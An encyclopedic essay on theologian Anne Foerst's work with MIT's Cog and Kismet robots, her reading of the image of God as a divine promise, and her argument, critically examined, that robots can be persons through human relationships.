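# Anne Foerst on Robots, Personhood and the Image of God

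## A theologian in the MIT robot laboratory

Anne Foerst is a German Protestant theologian and computer scientist. In the 1990s she was theological adviser to the engineers who built two humanoid robots, Cog and Kismet, at the Artificial Intelligence Laboratory of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Her best-known claim, which she set out at length in her book *God in the Machine* (2004), is that a robot cannot be human but can be a person, because personhood comes from relationships rather than abilities. The claim owes much to the engineers' view of intelligence and to how people behaved in front of their robots.

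Foerst studied theology, computer science and philosophy, mostly at Bonn, and took her doctorate in theology at Bochum, according to her St. Bonaventure University faculty profile, *Foerst, Anne*. *Do Androids Dream?* (Dreifus, 2000), a New York Times interview, describes her as a Lutheran minister who supported herself through eight years of higher education by repairing computers. Joseph Weizenbaum, an AI professor at MIT whom she met when he gave a talk in Germany, invited her to America. In the 1960s he had written ELIZA, a simple question-and-answer program, and he became a critic of AI after his students began using it to work through their personal problems. In a 2004 interview with Berkeley Groks, *Deus ex Machina*, Foerst recalled thinking that he hoped she would become a critic too. She said she never did, because "there is too much reason behind it."

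Foerst joined the roboticist Rodney Brooks's group at MIT in about 1995. Religion News Service reported in 1999 that she had spent four years at MIT. She recalled that Cog was a year old when she arrived, and *Humanoid Robots*, by Adams, Breazeal and colleagues, dates the start of the project to 1993. Her web page, *Dr. Foerst*, lists a talk she gave at Harvard Divinity School in November 1995 on how to build android robots as a theologian.

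By September 2002 she was a visiting professor at St. Bonaventure University in New York State, according to the University of Waterloo's *Pascal Lectures 2002-2003* (2002). She is now professor of computer science there, and the university also lists her as director of its Individualized Major Program. Francisco José Génova, a Spanish priest, wrote his doctoral thesis on her MIT years. In *Book Explores AI, Theology* (2016), a notice of the resulting book, Foerst welcomes his criticism that her idea of personhood is too vague. More recently she has lectured on large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. *AI fact vs. fiction vs. the future* (Barreto, 2024) reports that she told church leaders that such models have no body, do not reflect on themselves and will not reach human consciousness. Her point about the body comes directly from the case Brooks's group was making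 thirty years earlier.

### Cog and Kismet

Classical AI treats intelligence as abstract reasoning, such as chess or theorem proving, that can run on any hardware. Engineers who accept this can write the reasoning program first and connect it to cameras and motors later. In *Building Brains for Bodies*, the founding proposal for Cog, Brooks and Stein (1993) called the result a "brain-in-a-box". They argued that this approach starts with symbols and so leaves out the hard part, which is explaining how a machine would get them. A program that reasons about dolphins, for example, needs a symbol for "dolphin", and that symbol has to come from something seen, heard or touched. Brooks and Stein compared this problem to circuit design. Engineers think in ones and zeros, but a circuit runs on voltages, and they can understand some of its behavior, such as a switch bouncing between on and off, only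 by looking at the voltages.

Embodied AI, the alternative they proposed, holds that intelligence arises only in a body that interacts with the world and with others. *Alternative Essences of Intelligence* (Brooks, Breazeal and colleagues, 1998) supported it with evidence about people. In one experiment, subjects copied a display of blocks while the experimenters secretly changed it, and the subjects noticed only the most drastic changes. They had not kept a full model of the scene in their heads, but looked again when they needed to. Other evidence came from patients whose brain hemispheres had been surgically disconnected. One half of a patient's brain saw a snow scene and picked out a shovel. The other half, which controls speech and had seen only a chicken's leg, explained that one needs a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. Brooks and colleagues concluded that humans have no single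 control center. Findings like these count against the classical picture of human thought, but they leave open whether something quite unlike a human could think without a body. Foerst's verdict on language models depends on that question.

Cog was the attempt to build a machine on these lines. It had a head, torso and arms, with twenty-one independently movable joints, but no legs, because engineering them would have taken all the team's time. In place of a central processor, it had many sets of computers spread around the robot, each representing a different part of a nervous system. According to MIT News' *MIT team is building a humanoid robot*, the ones for motor control filled a rack the size of a refrigerator. Cog learned by trial and error, in roughly the order an infant does. It first learned to flick its eyes onto an object. The team then used what Cog had learned about vision and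 eye movement to teach it to reach toward a target, which made the second task easier. On related robot heads, the group worked on the beginnings of eye contact. The system could spot a face, turn its eyes to it and find the eyes within it.

One episode from the project bears directly on Foerst's later argument. Cynthia Breazeal, then a graduate student, wiggled an eraser in front of Cog, and Cog reached for it. She wiggled it again, and Cog reached again. Brooks was startled when he watched the videotape, because nobody had yet programmed Cog to take turns. He explained in Discover's *The Robot That Loves People* that Breazeal was unknowingly supplying the turn-taking herself and making a game out of the robot's small movements, so most of the social exchange came from her.

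Breazeal came to think Cog was the wrong body for such exchanges. It was as tall as a very large man and had no facial expressions, so people would not treat it as a baby. In the summer of 1997 she began to rebuild a spare Cog head as Kismet, with big blue eyes and movable brows, ears and lips. Its software had three "drives", one for people, one for toys and other objects, and one for rest, each with a normal range. When Kismet was left alone, its social drive drifted out of range in one direction, and it looked sad and searched for a face. Too much stimulation pushed the drive out of range in the other direction, and Kismet looked annoyed and turned away. The right amount of attention made it smile again. Breazeal said that people who saw Cog tended to call it interesting, whereas people who met Kismet said they had made it happy.

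Foerst preferred Kismet just as strongly. "From then on, Cog was dead to me," she told Berkeley Groks. Cog's size made people anxious, the team struggled for years to coordinate its body, and it did too much on its own. She had wanted a robot that only reacted to people, since she holds that humans exist only in relation. Kismet did not quite meet this aim, because its drives shifted even when nobody was there. She most valued its effect on an audience. People outside the field found Kismet more fascinating than Cog and more frightening, because they felt things toward it that they did not want to feel toward a machine. Foerst used it to show people how readily they respond socially to almost anything.

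Foerst gave Dreifus two reasons for having a theological adviser in the laboratory. The first was that anyone who builds a machine on the model of a human makes assumptions about what humans are, and theologians have long experience with that question. The second was moral: robots that lead people to treat them as persons raise the question of when, if ever, one may no longer switch them off. At the start of the project, Brooks joked to MIT News (1994) that he would know it had succeeded when his graduate students felt bad about switching Cog off. Foerst thought that moment was at least fifty years away and expected the builders to be the ones to recognize it, since they would know what was inside. Day to day, she challenged computer scientists by pointing out beliefs they had mistaken for science, and she explained AI to ministers and theologians. Her influence on the machines is harder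 to establish. She says that she had long urged a more relational robot and that Breazeal "had the same ideas", while Breazeal told Discover that Kismet grew out of her own reading on child development.

### The courage to doubt

Foerst had worked out early on how a theologian and an AI researcher might talk to each other. "Artificial Intelligence: Walking the Boundary" (Foerst, 1996) starts from the field's two aims. One is to build useful tools. The other is to learn about human intelligence by building intelligent machines and watching what they do. The second aim makes sense only if humans and machines are fundamentally the same kind of thing, because otherwise we could learn nothing about ourselves from a robot's behavior.

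She writes that this assumption is consistent and suits the research, and that biology keeps adding to its support by linking particular feelings to hormones and brain activity. Computers have also passed limits that critics said they would never pass. She does not call the assumption false, but she objects that researchers hold it without noticing. She draws on the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, who argued that scientists commit to a framework partly for reasons beyond evidence, and who described a change of framework as a conversion.

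Her account of the human side comes from Paul Tillich, a Protestant theologian who taught at Harvard and lectured at MIT. Tillich described life as a struggle with three polarities. People want to be individuals and also to belong to a community. They want what is new (Tillich's "dynamics") and also the safety of tradition ("form"). They want to be free, but they know that every decision has causes, which he called fate. Each pole has its own fear. A person may fear losing her social ties and also fear disappearing into the group. Tillich defined sin as the tendency to make one pole absolute and ignore the other. He kept the word "sin" rather than "estrangement" because estrangement only happens to people, while sin is also something they do.

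On this view, AI removes the tensions by explaining them mechanically. A community becomes a large system with persons as its parts. Novelty becomes a chaotic process that is mechanical but hard to predict. Freedom becomes an illusion that lasts only because nobody can calculate all the causes of a choice. Tillich would have called this sin, because it is a flight from the polarities.

Foerst then avoids using this diagnosis against researchers, because a researcher who hears that his worldview is a symptom of sin will stop listening, and the two camps will be back where they began. She turns instead to the doctrine of justification, Martin Luther's teaching that God accepts people as they are, before they have achieved anything. Tillich called the confidence that follows from this "the courage to be", and Foerst draws from it a "courage to doubt". An insecure person clings to a worldview,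 but someone whose standing does not depend on being right can question theirs and even doubt that God exists. In practice, each side should admit that its reasoning rests on its own starting points, acknowledge the hopes and fears attached to them, and let the other's insights enlarge its picture of human beings while remaining convinced of its own. AI research can explain how the brain works, which theology cannot do, and theology can address meaning and dignity.

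The difficulty is that the security comes from faith. Foerst gives the theologian a religious reason to doubt herself, but she gives an atheist engineer the same advice without that reason. She writes as though justification applied to both of them. A believer may well think it does, but the engineer has no reason to accept that premise.

### God and Computers

In the fall of 1997 Foerst tried the method in public. She taught "God and Computers", a credit course for engineers in MIT's department of electrical engineering and computer science, with readings from Aristotle, Isaac Asimov, Tillich and Brooks. MIT News' *New 'God and Computers' lectures, course at MIT this fall* reported that the proposal had won a Templeton Award as one of the hundred best on religion and science worldwide. Ten public lectures accompanied the course. The program in *invitation to public lecture series* (Foerst,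 1997) includes Brooks on "Artificial Humanity", the neuroscientist Francisco Varela, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil on "The Age of Spiritual Machines". The speakers came from atheist, Buddhist, Christian, Hindu, Jewish and other backgrounds.

A fierce argument by e-mail followed. The Christian Science Monitor's *Reassessing The Role* quotes Marvin Minsky, who founded the laboratory in 1959, calling the course a likely "evangelical enterprise". It also quotes a sophomore who wrote in the student newspaper that the course insulted "one of the last bastions of rational thought". Foerst later spoke of a "real war" in which some people tried to get rid of her and many others stood by her.

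Minsky had a better argument than the word "evangelical" suggests. The list of speakers is a fair answer to the charge of preaching, but Minsky also told Religion News Service that merely appearing to take the subject seriously makes it look like "a respectable contender among serious theories", and that, like creationism, it was probably bad for young students. This objection would hold even if Foerst never preached. Students who cannot yet judge a field rely on what their professors treat as worth a course. Scientific theories earn that standing through exposure to tests that could prove them wrong, which a doctrine held on faith has not faced. Foerst had also lent support to his objection by telling MIT News she hoped scientists would see that, since AI's answers to existential questions are limited, religion "might be equally valid to look at".

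The head of the department, Paul Penfield, opened the series with a lecture that partly answered the objection. In *God, the Scientist*, Penfield (1997) judged a line from a campfire song, that the sky is blue because God made it so, as a scientific theory. He found that it is inaccurate (it predicts a blue sky at night), is not built from simple concepts, and suggests no new experiments. But he added that science also rests on assumptions it cannot prove, and he doubted that it would ever explain the mind, so people must reason about love or grief in some other way. On this view, religion is not a scientific theory, and a course can study it without pretending that it is. The lecture does not settle whether an engineering department should offer that course.

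Foerst conceded to Religion News Service that Minsky was right to be suspicious, because some theologians fear robots and will not even consider the questions. Her main reply, in 2004, was that the critics had a faith of their own. She saw nothing wrong with roboticists assuming that humans are some kind of machine, which they have to do for their work. But she argued that a scientist who declares that humans are "nothing but machines" has turned a working assumption into a statement about reality, and so has become religious. She said the same of colleagues who expected to live forever by copying their brains into computers. She also criticized believers who try to prove that humans are more than machines, because they have no evidence of a soul.

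The reply works against anyone who thinks the laboratory has already proved that humans are only machines, but it is weaker against Minsky. Although neither view can be proved, one may have more support than the other, and Foerst had conceded in 1996 that discoveries keep favoring the mechanical view. A critic could accept that "nothing but machines" goes beyond the evidence but still think it a reasonable bet and want theology taught somewhere else. MIT let the project continue. The psychologist Steven Pinker was among the speakers in 1998, and the computer scientist Donald Knuth gave six lectures on his own faith in 1999.

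Brooks, who called himself a "strong atheist", agreed with Minsky about the science but sided with Foerst. He told Religion News Service that scientifically his children were "bags of skin full of molecules interacting", but that he loved them and did not treat them that way. He said he lived on "two completely different levels", and he suspected that religious scientists did something similar. Foerst made this her main example. For her, the two levels are two true stories that nobody can merge into one. A surgeon needs the story in which a human is a mechanism, and anyone who argues against genocide needs the one in which a human is more. Brooks's remark does not go that far, since a man can love his children and still think that only the molecular account is true. Foerst's position requires the second story to be true as well as humane, and in a 1998 paper on Cog she tried to work out what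 kind of truth it could have.

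## Cog and the image of God: promise, fear and human uniqueness

*Cog, a Humanoid Robot, and the Question of the Image of God* (Foerst, 1998) appeared in March 1998 in Zygon, a journal of religion and science. Foerst begins with how scientists and theologians usually deal with each other. Some fight, as creationists and evolutionists do, and some treat their subjects as separate and leave each other alone. Others try to fit both accounts into one picture of the world, or credit religion with giving scientists their trust that the universe makes sense. Foerst thinks they all assume that there is one objective world and that a good theory describes it. She calls this the Cartesian approach, after René Descartes. Anyone who holds this view and reads both the Big Bang and the six days of Genesis as descriptions has to resolve the conflict between them, because a coherent description cannot contradict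 itself.

Foerst's alternative, the symbolic approach, treats every description of reality as metaphorical, which is why she holds that the scientific and religious stories about humans can both be true. She borrows from constructivism, a movement that began with the biologist Humberto Maturana and, as she presents it, rejected objective reality. She does not go that far, because she thinks most research would be impossible without the Cartesian assumption. She proposes only to set that assumption aside playfully and see how the conversation changes.

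### A triangle that nobody drew

Foerst explains the idea with two pictures. The first can be seen as either a vase or two faces, and a viewer who mentions only the vase has left something out. A Cartesian can accept this, because both shapes are on the page. The second, the Kanizsa triangle, is harder for a Cartesian to accept. Three incomplete circles are placed so that most people see a triangle between them, though the triangle is supplied by the viewer's visual system and was never drawn. No measurement of the page will prove it to someone who cannot see it, yet for those who do, it is as real as the circles. Foerst suggests that scientific and theological descriptions are both partly constructed in this way and answer different types of question. Religion has to use symbols to deal with needs such as the need for meaning. Here she follows Tillich, who held that a symbol takes part in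 what it points to and opens up levels of reality that otherwise stay closed.

The triangle illustrates part of Foerst's view well. People still see it after learning how the effect works, and someone could likewise know every mechanism in the human body and still see a person with dignity. But psychologists can say exactly what is on the page, and it does not include a triangle. An engineer could similarly agree that people cannot help seeing dignity in one another, but say that it is not there. According to Foerst, Cog's builders already considered consciousness illusory and thought a sufficiently complex Cog might develop the same illusion. Her example gives them no reason to treat dignity differently.

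### Why Cog frightened people

Foerst gives two reasons for the hostility to Cog. First, people expect a machine to be obedient, reliable and inflexible, but Cog made eye contact and grasped things. Even visitors who thought well of the project felt uncomfortable. Second, visitors noticed how little separated them from the robot during these exchanges, which made them aware of the machinery in themselves. Cognitive science adds to the worry by finding mechanisms even for emotions. If the team built these mechanisms into Cog and they worked, that would support the theory that humans are nothing but machines.

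Gerhart and Russell (1998), in *Cog Is to Us as We Are to God*, one of two responses that Zygon printed in June, asked whether Foerst had any data on how common this fear was, since people who watched *Star Wars* did not seem to be afraid of R2-D2. In her September reply, *Embodied AI, Creation, and Cog* (Foerst, 1998), she cited the reactions of her own visitors and lecture audiences, as well as the sociologist Sherry Turkle. Brooks (2002), in *Flesh and Machines*, quotes Turkle's account of meeting Cog. The robot's head turned to follow her, and she was embarrassed to find that this made her happy. She competed with another visitor for its attention. She left "shaken" by her own reaction rather than by anything Cog could do.

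This fits Foerst's second reason well, although Turkle describes pleasure followed by unease, which is not quite fear. R2-D2 is a weak counterexample because it looks nothing like a human and nobody in a cinema has to interact with it. Still, one sociologist's visit and Foerst's memories of her audiences show that some people had this reaction, but not how many.

People who dislike the thought of being machines usually answer with a list of things machines cannot do, which often includes self-consciousness, emotion and creativity. Foerst thinks this list can only get shorter. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published *What Computers Can't Do* in 1972 and *What Computers Still Can't Do* in 1992, by which time, she notes, he had to admit that machines had passed many of the limits he had set. When Garry Kasparov beat IBM's Deep Blue in 1996, people thought winning at chess took human inspiration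 that a machine lacked. After Deep Blue later won, many commentators decided that chess was not so special. Foerst could still write in 1998 that no program had come close to passing the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a human and a program and tries to tell them apart. She pointed out that the judge may ask about love, religious experience or the weather, all of which chatbots now discuss fluently.

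Brooks calls Dreyfus's campaign a "rearguard action", though he grants that Dreyfus was right about how much human intelligence depends on having a body. He thinks Dreyfus was wrong to conclude that no machine could ever do what AI researchers had not yet achieved. Machines have passed many supposed limits, but this does not prove that they will pass every one. Foerst's argument does not require them to, because anyone who rests human worth on an ability has to worry about each new machine, even if machines never match every human ability. Brooks ranks intelligent machines with the discoveries of Galileo and Darwin as a third great blow to human "specialness", and he thinks critics such as Weizenbaum are simply afraid to give it up. Foerst wants to keep human worth but base it on something that does not depend on outperforming machines.

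### The image as a promise

She finds that basis in Genesis 1:26–27, where God makes humankind in God's own image and gives it dominion over the animals. The passage does not define the image. The church fathers identified it with the highest part of the human being, the seat of reason, freedom and love, and many later theologians have also tied it to some human feature. Foerst instead follows Luther. According to Bengard (2023), in *The Human Being Created in the Image of God*, Luther held in a disputation of 1536 that reason distinguishes humans from other creatures, but that they are human because of their relation to God, which comes from outside them. For Foerst, the image is God's promise to start and maintain a relationship with humans.

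To explain how a promise could do this, Foerst draws on Oswald Bayer, a Lutheran theologian at Tübingen who applied J. L. Austin's notion of a performative to theology. A performative is an utterance that does what it says, as "I promise" makes a promise. Shawn Lazar gives a simple example in *Theology the Lutheran Way*, his Grace Evangelical Society review of one of Bayer's books. The sentence "Peter and Chloe exchanged vows" reports a wedding, whereas the vows themselves marry them. Bayer's own example is absolution, in which a priest tells a repentant sinner that God forgives him. Luther at first thought the priest was reporting forgiveness that God had already granted, but later came to believe that the priest's words bring it about. Foerst reads the image of God in the same way, as God's words creating a relationship that did not exist before rather than reporting a feature of the human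 species.

Foerst notes that God's words, unlike ordinary promises, take effect only if the listener trusts them. Nobody can check them from outside. Their truth lies in the relationship between God and the listener, and she writes that God "does not want to exist for us otherwise" than in this relationship.

Reviewing another of Bayer's books, *Martin Luther's Theology*, the philosopher Dennis Bielfeldt found a gap in this argument. The sentence "I promise to pay $1000" does not describe anything, he argues, but it presupposes that the speaker, the hearer and the money exist and that the speaker ought to pay. A divine promise likewise presupposes that God exists. He adds that on Austin's account people can keep or break a promise, but the promise itself is neither true nor false, so it is unclear what Bayer means by its truth. *Luthers reformatorischer Durchbruch. Zur auseinandersetzung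 mit Oswald Bayers Promissio-verständnis* (2006) accepts much of Bayer's reading but also rejects his claim that it rules out verifying theological statements. Both criticisms apply to Foerst, who took over the argument. If the image is a promise, that explains why no examination of a human being would ever find it, but her account still requires somebody to have made the promise.

This gives Foerst an account of dignity that does not depend on what a person can do. God has chosen humans as partners to talk to, and they can rely on this whatever their mistakes. It is less clear whether the promise covers everyone. If God's words work only for those who trust them, unbelievers seem to be excluded. Luther's full view makes this problem worse. Bengard explains that Luther thought humans had lost the image completely at the Fall and could recover it only through Christ, which Foerst leaves out.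 Genesis 9:6, which she also quotes, supports her account better. It condemns killing a human because God made humans in his image, it comes after the Fall, and it makes no exception for unbelievers. In her September reply, Foerst says that God's commitment is universal, so the promise covers atheist engineers too, but that a person's own commitment establishes the relationship. Since the relationship never begins for some people, dignity must come from the promise alone.

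The same passage in Genesis gives humans dominion over the animals, and people have often used it to justify exploiting them. Foerst reads dominion as responsibility, so humans may rule only as long as their rule serves those they rule. Humans are also part of creation and get their food from God, as the animals do. She also notes that God creates the human being as man and woman, who together are the image of God. In the second creation story, God says it is not good for the man to be alone. She concludes that people can live up to the image only in community.

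### What follows for machines

Near the end of the March paper, Foerst writes that the image "does not distinguish us qualitatively from animals" and therefore cannot do so from machines either. Three pages earlier, while presenting Luther, she wrote that the image "distinguishes us from animals". The two statements are compatible if the image marks only a difference of relation, as a promise to one of two sisters singles her out without changing what she is made of.

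Foerst concludes only that the image of God marks no difference in kind between humans and machines. This leaves open whether something else, such as consciousness, does.

She also does not say that Cog bears the image. She calls Cog a creature of humans, as humans are creatures of God. It reflects human creativity, which she describes as part of the image, and so mirrors God's own creative power. Building a humanoid therefore need not be an arrogant attempt to be like God. Later writers have nonetheless listed her paper among speculations that androids might carry the image. This is understandable, because if the image requires no particular ability, a robot's lack of an ability cannot rule it out. But a promise also needs someone to make it, and in Genesis God makes this one to humans. *Performing the "imago Dei"* (2018) goes further by using "performative" in a different sense. For Foerst,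 God is the one who performs, whereas in the 2018 work the bearers of the image perform it in concrete situations, and bearing it depends on neither human DNA nor membership in the species.

Her remark about creativity fits badly with the rest of the paper, because creativity is an ability. If it is part of the image, then the image is more than a promise, and a machine that created things would seem to share in it. She may have meant that creativity results from the relationship with God, which is how she reports the church fathers thought of reason. But she does not explain this, and her remark allows the kind of comparison she was trying to avoid.

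### Gerhart, Russell and Reich

Mary Gerhart, a professor of religious studies, and Allan Melvin Russell, a physicist, saw a different inconsistency. Cog's builders insisted that the robot needed a humanlike body to learn from humans, so Gerhart and Russell ask why humans would not need some actual likeness to God to relate to God. They object that Foerst requires likeness of Cog but leaves humans with only a promise, which they compare to "picking up a puppy at the pound". This sounds to them like a covenant, and they complain that she ignores scholarship on the Hebrew words for "image" and "likeness". The first may originally have meant an exact replica, and a later writer may have added the second to soften it. They also notice that her visitors feel fascination and fear before Cog, much as the theologian Rudolf Otto described people's experience of the divine, while God receives only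 placid trust. They call the result "a bleached theology and a romanticized robotology".

Foerst replied that she was delighted by the parallel, in which God might have created humans to learn about God, as the engineers built Cog to learn about humans. She had left it out deliberately, because she wanted to talk with AI researchers and the parallel assumes a God in whom Cog's builders do not believe. That explains the omission, but it does not show that the image involves no likeness. Her own reading assumes God just as much, and if she can offer engineers the promise as a story, she could offer them the likeness as a story too. Xu (2026), in *The Imago Dei*, tries to accommodate both views by taking the image to refer to the stories of God and humans and also to something within the human person that motivates people to tell them.

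The other response in June, from K. Helmut Reich, a professor of religious studies who also did research in education at Fribourg, was friendlier. In *Cog and God*, Reich (1998) asked what Foerst meant by calling symbols "transcendent". He asked whether they go beyond the here and now, reach something nobody can experience directly, such as another person's consciousness, or point outside ordinary reality altogether. Foerst answered that people do not choose a description of reality by reason alone. They commit themselves to the one that best fits their experience and character and whose stories move them most, and so join a community of people with the same commitment. This shared commitment opens up levels of reality that a person could not otherwise reach. By that standard, the Cog group's commitment to Embodied AI is as transcendent as a congregation's faith. Her answer does not establish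 that symbols point outside ordinary reality, which is the meaning most believers would want.

Reich also doubted that engineers could see the theologians' "triangle". He suggested a picture of God closer to evolutionary thinking, a God who experiments and learns. Foerst relied instead on each side spending time inside the other's way of thinking, as she had done by joining Brooks's laboratory. She does not say what would lead the engineers to reciprocate, and she insists that theologians must not force them.

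Reich's question about relationships matters more for Foerst's later work. Developmental psychologists believe that close relationships can transform people, as falling in love may, or hold them back, as abuse does. Reich asked how Cog would experience such relationships and how they would affect it. Foerst did not address this in her reply, except to say that Cog learns through interaction, including with humans. A robot may strongly affect people without the relationship having a comparable effect on the robot.

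### Can both accounts be true?

Foerst's commentators thought she was too optimistic about Cog, but she replied that she expected the project to fail. Brooks's insect robots were among the best anyone had built, yet they fell short of real insects, and humans are far more complex. She thought Cog had a better chance than any earlier AI project, but she saw that it could do little compared with a newborn. She refused to use this as an argument against the project because that would have put her in Dreyfus's position. For the sake of the conversation, she accepted the engineers' premise that Cog could in principle become humanlike.

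She then made a more damaging admission, that the image of God and the AI account of humans are "mutually exclusive" and "cannot both be considered factual". In March she had called the story of God's relationship with humans as valid as the mechanical one and had said that Embodied AI does not contradict the points of the creation story. She tries to resolve the conflict by accepting neither account as fact. But she also says, against the constructivists, that there is a reality independent of us. If so, either God has made humans a promise or God has not, regardless of which story people find more moving. Her argument that nobody can describe reality in a universally acceptable way shows at most that the disagreement will continue, not that neither side is right.

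This matters most for dignity. If people adopt the story that best fits their experience and character, those unmoved by the story of human dignity have no reason to accept it, and they are the people who most need its restraint. Brooks was more candid about the conflict, calling his two ways of seeing his children "two sets of inconsistent beliefs" in a passage quoted by Christianity Today.

Foerst's reading of Genesis gives her a better answer than the symbolic approach does. If the image were a soul or a special faculty, a complete mechanical account of humans might rule it out. But God could make a promise to a creature that works entirely by mechanisms, and no discovery about those mechanisms would be evidence against the promise. The two accounts conflict only if someone adds that the mechanical one is the whole truth about humans. Otherwise, both could be factual. To take this position,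 Foerst would have to defend the existence of the God who makes the promise, an argument she had hoped to avoid with the engineers.

The symbolic approach remains useful as advice to try out the other side's assumptions in a conversation before attacking them. By September, Foerst herself was asking for little more than that. She conceded that her account of the Cartesian approach was simplistic and her suggestions for the symbolic one superficial, and said she had never meant to lay the foundation for a new theory of knowledge.

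## God in the Machine: robots as persons

In *God in the Machine*, which Dutton published at the end of 2004, Foerst argues that a robot can be a person. She recalls that the Harvard theologian Harvey Cox visited the robot Cog in the fall of 1995, saw its eyes following him and reached out to shake its hand. The theologians and scientists present let out "a collective gasp". Glenn (2012) quotes the passage in *Brainiac Q&A (17)*, a reprint of a Boston Globe interview with Foerst from February 2005. Publishers Weekly, in its review *God in the Machine*, found her effective on the importance of the body but "generally less persuasive" on the flexibility of personhood.

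### Golems and Frankenstein's creature

Foerst regards building a humanoid robot as a spiritual act. She told Berkeley Groks that engineers who try to make something that moves and thinks like a human come to admire nature more, which for her means admiring God's creation. Her model is the golem, an artificial human formed from clay. She said that making a golem was a prayer in thirteenth-century Jewish mysticism, and that several leading early AI researchers came from this tradition and saw the golem builders as their ancestors.

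Montgomery considers the section on golem stories the book's strongest in a 2006 review, also titled *God in the Machine*. In these stories, golems are helpful servants, but they can get out of hand if the maker's intention is not pure and worshipful. Humans are both creators and God's creations, and whatever they make enters the same world of sin and ambiguity.

In the Globe interview, Foerst also cited Psalm 139, translating one line as "You created me as a golem in my mother's womb". Most English Bibles translate "golem" here as something like "unformed substance". She argued that God built humans much as engineers now build social robots, and that God loves them despite knowing all their imperfections. The comparison suggests how a maker should treat a creature, but the psalm is about a human embryo and gives no evidence that a robot has any standing with God.

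Foerst also thinks that building robots teaches humility. She told Dreifus that the best robot, after years of work by brilliant engineers, was "still dumber than an insect". In *The ethics of AI and robotics*, an essay for the World Association for Christian Communication (WACC), she added that AI's successes teach humility too, because they show that human intelligence is not so special. The essay is undated, but it links to a news story of May 25, 2022, and discusses GPT-3 without mentioning ChatGPT, which came out that November, so she probably wrote it between those dates. If success and failure both teach humility, the lesson depends more on the builder's attitude than on how the robots turn out, since an engineer who starts out arrogant could take either result differently.

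Foerst told Berkeley Groks that she hoped robots would become "our future partner species". She said that humans try to talk to chimps and dolphins and search for extraterrestrials because they are lonely, and she traced this loneliness to their lost relationship with God. She believed that robots could become intelligent only by growing up among people, as infants do, so she thought their builders would have to treat them well. Frankenstein is her example of a builder who did not. In her reading, the creature turns evil because its maker abandons it, though people usually tell the story as one of a monster that turns on humanity. "Where should the goodness come from when he never experienced it himself?" she asked Dreifus. Her reading makes the builder responsible for a creature before anyone has decided whether it is a person, although a novel is not evidence of what a neglected robot would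 do.

### The argument for personhood

DeBaets (2012), in *The Robot as Person*, a dissertation on theology and humanoid robots, quotes the book's boldest claim, that "every empirical criterion that might exclude Kismet" from the community of persons would exclude human beings as well. Together with what Foerst told the Globe, it gives the following argument:

1. Any test of ability that Kismet fails, some humans also fail, such as babies and people with Alzheimer's disease.
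2. Those humans are persons, so personhood does not depend on passing such a test.
3. What makes them persons is that other people interact with them and give them a part in shared stories.
4. People also bond with particular robots and give them a part in their stories.
5. A particular robot can therefore be a person, although it is not human.

The last step relies on a distinction between being human and being a person. For Foerst, being human means needing to take part in telling the stories people use to make sense of the world and themselves. A person only has to play a role in those stories, even a passive one. Babies and Alzheimer's patients do not tell their own stories, she said, but others include them.

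Foerst's claim about Kismet is too strong. Having human parents is an empirical criterion, and it excludes Kismet without excluding any human. She would call this criterion arbitrary. According to DeBaets, Foerst counts speciesism, like racism and sexism, as a form of exclusion that damages people's capacity for compassion. In the WACC essay, Foerst adds that no animal has an inbuilt sense of its own species, so people do not automatically treat all humans better than other beings. But this is a claim about psychology, and people might still have good reasons to limit personhood to their own species.

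Foerst's argument works well against intelligence, language and self-reflection as tests of personhood, but it does not rule out the ability to suffer. Newborns and people with dementia can feel pain, whereas Kismet's sad face meant only that its social drive had drifted out of range. A test based on suffering would therefore exclude Kismet and still protect nearly everyone she is worried about, except perhaps patients in a permanent coma.

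### An infant, a coma patient and two robots

On Foerst's account, an infant is a person long before it can speak, because its parents talk to it and tell stories about it. A coma patient no longer responds to anyone but still has a passive role, because the family visits and remembers. Kismet counts as a person because of Breazeal, Foerst and the visitors who felt they had made it happy. An exact copy of Kismet left in a crate would have the same parts and software, but it would not be a person, because nobody would know it.

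Foerst seems willing to accept this. She writes in the WACC essay that people assign personhood to individuals, not to a whole species, and that some owners have a relationship with "a specific hardware" and would hate to give it up. A widow's wedding ring matters to her in a way that an identical ring does not. But other people take care of it for her sake, and nobody thinks the ring is a person. Foerst concludes that such "bonds need to be respected". If robot personhood amounts to no more than that, destroying Kismet would wrong the people who love it but not Kismet itself.

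Some humans are in the same position as the robot in the crate, such as a coma patient without family or a prisoner whom everyone has forgotten. Foerst wants to protect such people. She told the Globe that communities too often use skin color, religion or language to decide who is a person. But if communities make persons by including them, a community that shuts out a minority has not made a mistake about who its members are. To call the exclusion a mistake, Foerst needs a standard outside the community, and she finds it in God. According to the WACC essay, God assigned personhood to humans by creating them as "divine statues", and everyone should treat each human being accordingly.

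This protects the forgotten patient, at least for readers who believe in God, but it makes a robot's personhood look like a lesser kind than a human's. A human receives personhood from God and cannot lose it, while a robot receives it from a friend and may lose it when the friend dies or replaces it with a better model.

*Robot: Child of God* (2000), an earlier book chapter that KurzweilAI republished, suggests a solution. In it, Foerst wrote that God's promise to creation is universal, and she asked under what conditions God would accept a robot as a child. If God accepts some robots, their personhood is as secure as a human's. But God could then accept the robot in the crate too, and a bond with humans would only help people recognize that it was already a person.

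Foerst does not choose between these accounts. In the WACC essay she moves directly from saying that God assigns personhood to every human to saying that "we assign personhood" through interaction. The second claim does not follow from the first, because what God gives to every human cannot depend on how other people interact with them.

### Do people bond with machines?

In the WACC essay, Foerst supports her claim about bonding with two experiments, without naming the researchers. Both closely resemble work by Clifford Nass and colleagues in the 1990s, but her accounts are more dramatic than the published ones.

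In the first, as she tells it, schoolteachers and computer specialists try out a deliberately bad teaching program. When the computer they have been using asks what they think of the program, most of them are positive. They are less positive when they answer a second computer in another room, and they tell a human with pen and paper that no school should use the program. Foerst suggests that they wanted to spare the second computer's feelings about a "fellow" computer, or feared that it would pass on their criticism.

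*Are people polite to computers?* (Nass, Moon and Carney, 1999) reports a simpler result from two studies of thirty people each. Participants worked with a computer and then rated its performance in one of three ways: on the same computer, on a different but identical one, or on a paper questionnaire. Those who answered on the same computer gave higher and more uniform ratings than either of the other groups, and the second study found the same with computers that spoke. Since people were more generous only when they answered on the machine they were rating, the result does not support the kinship between computers that Foerst infers. However, *Mobile Health Interventions* confirms her claim that participants later denied having been polite.

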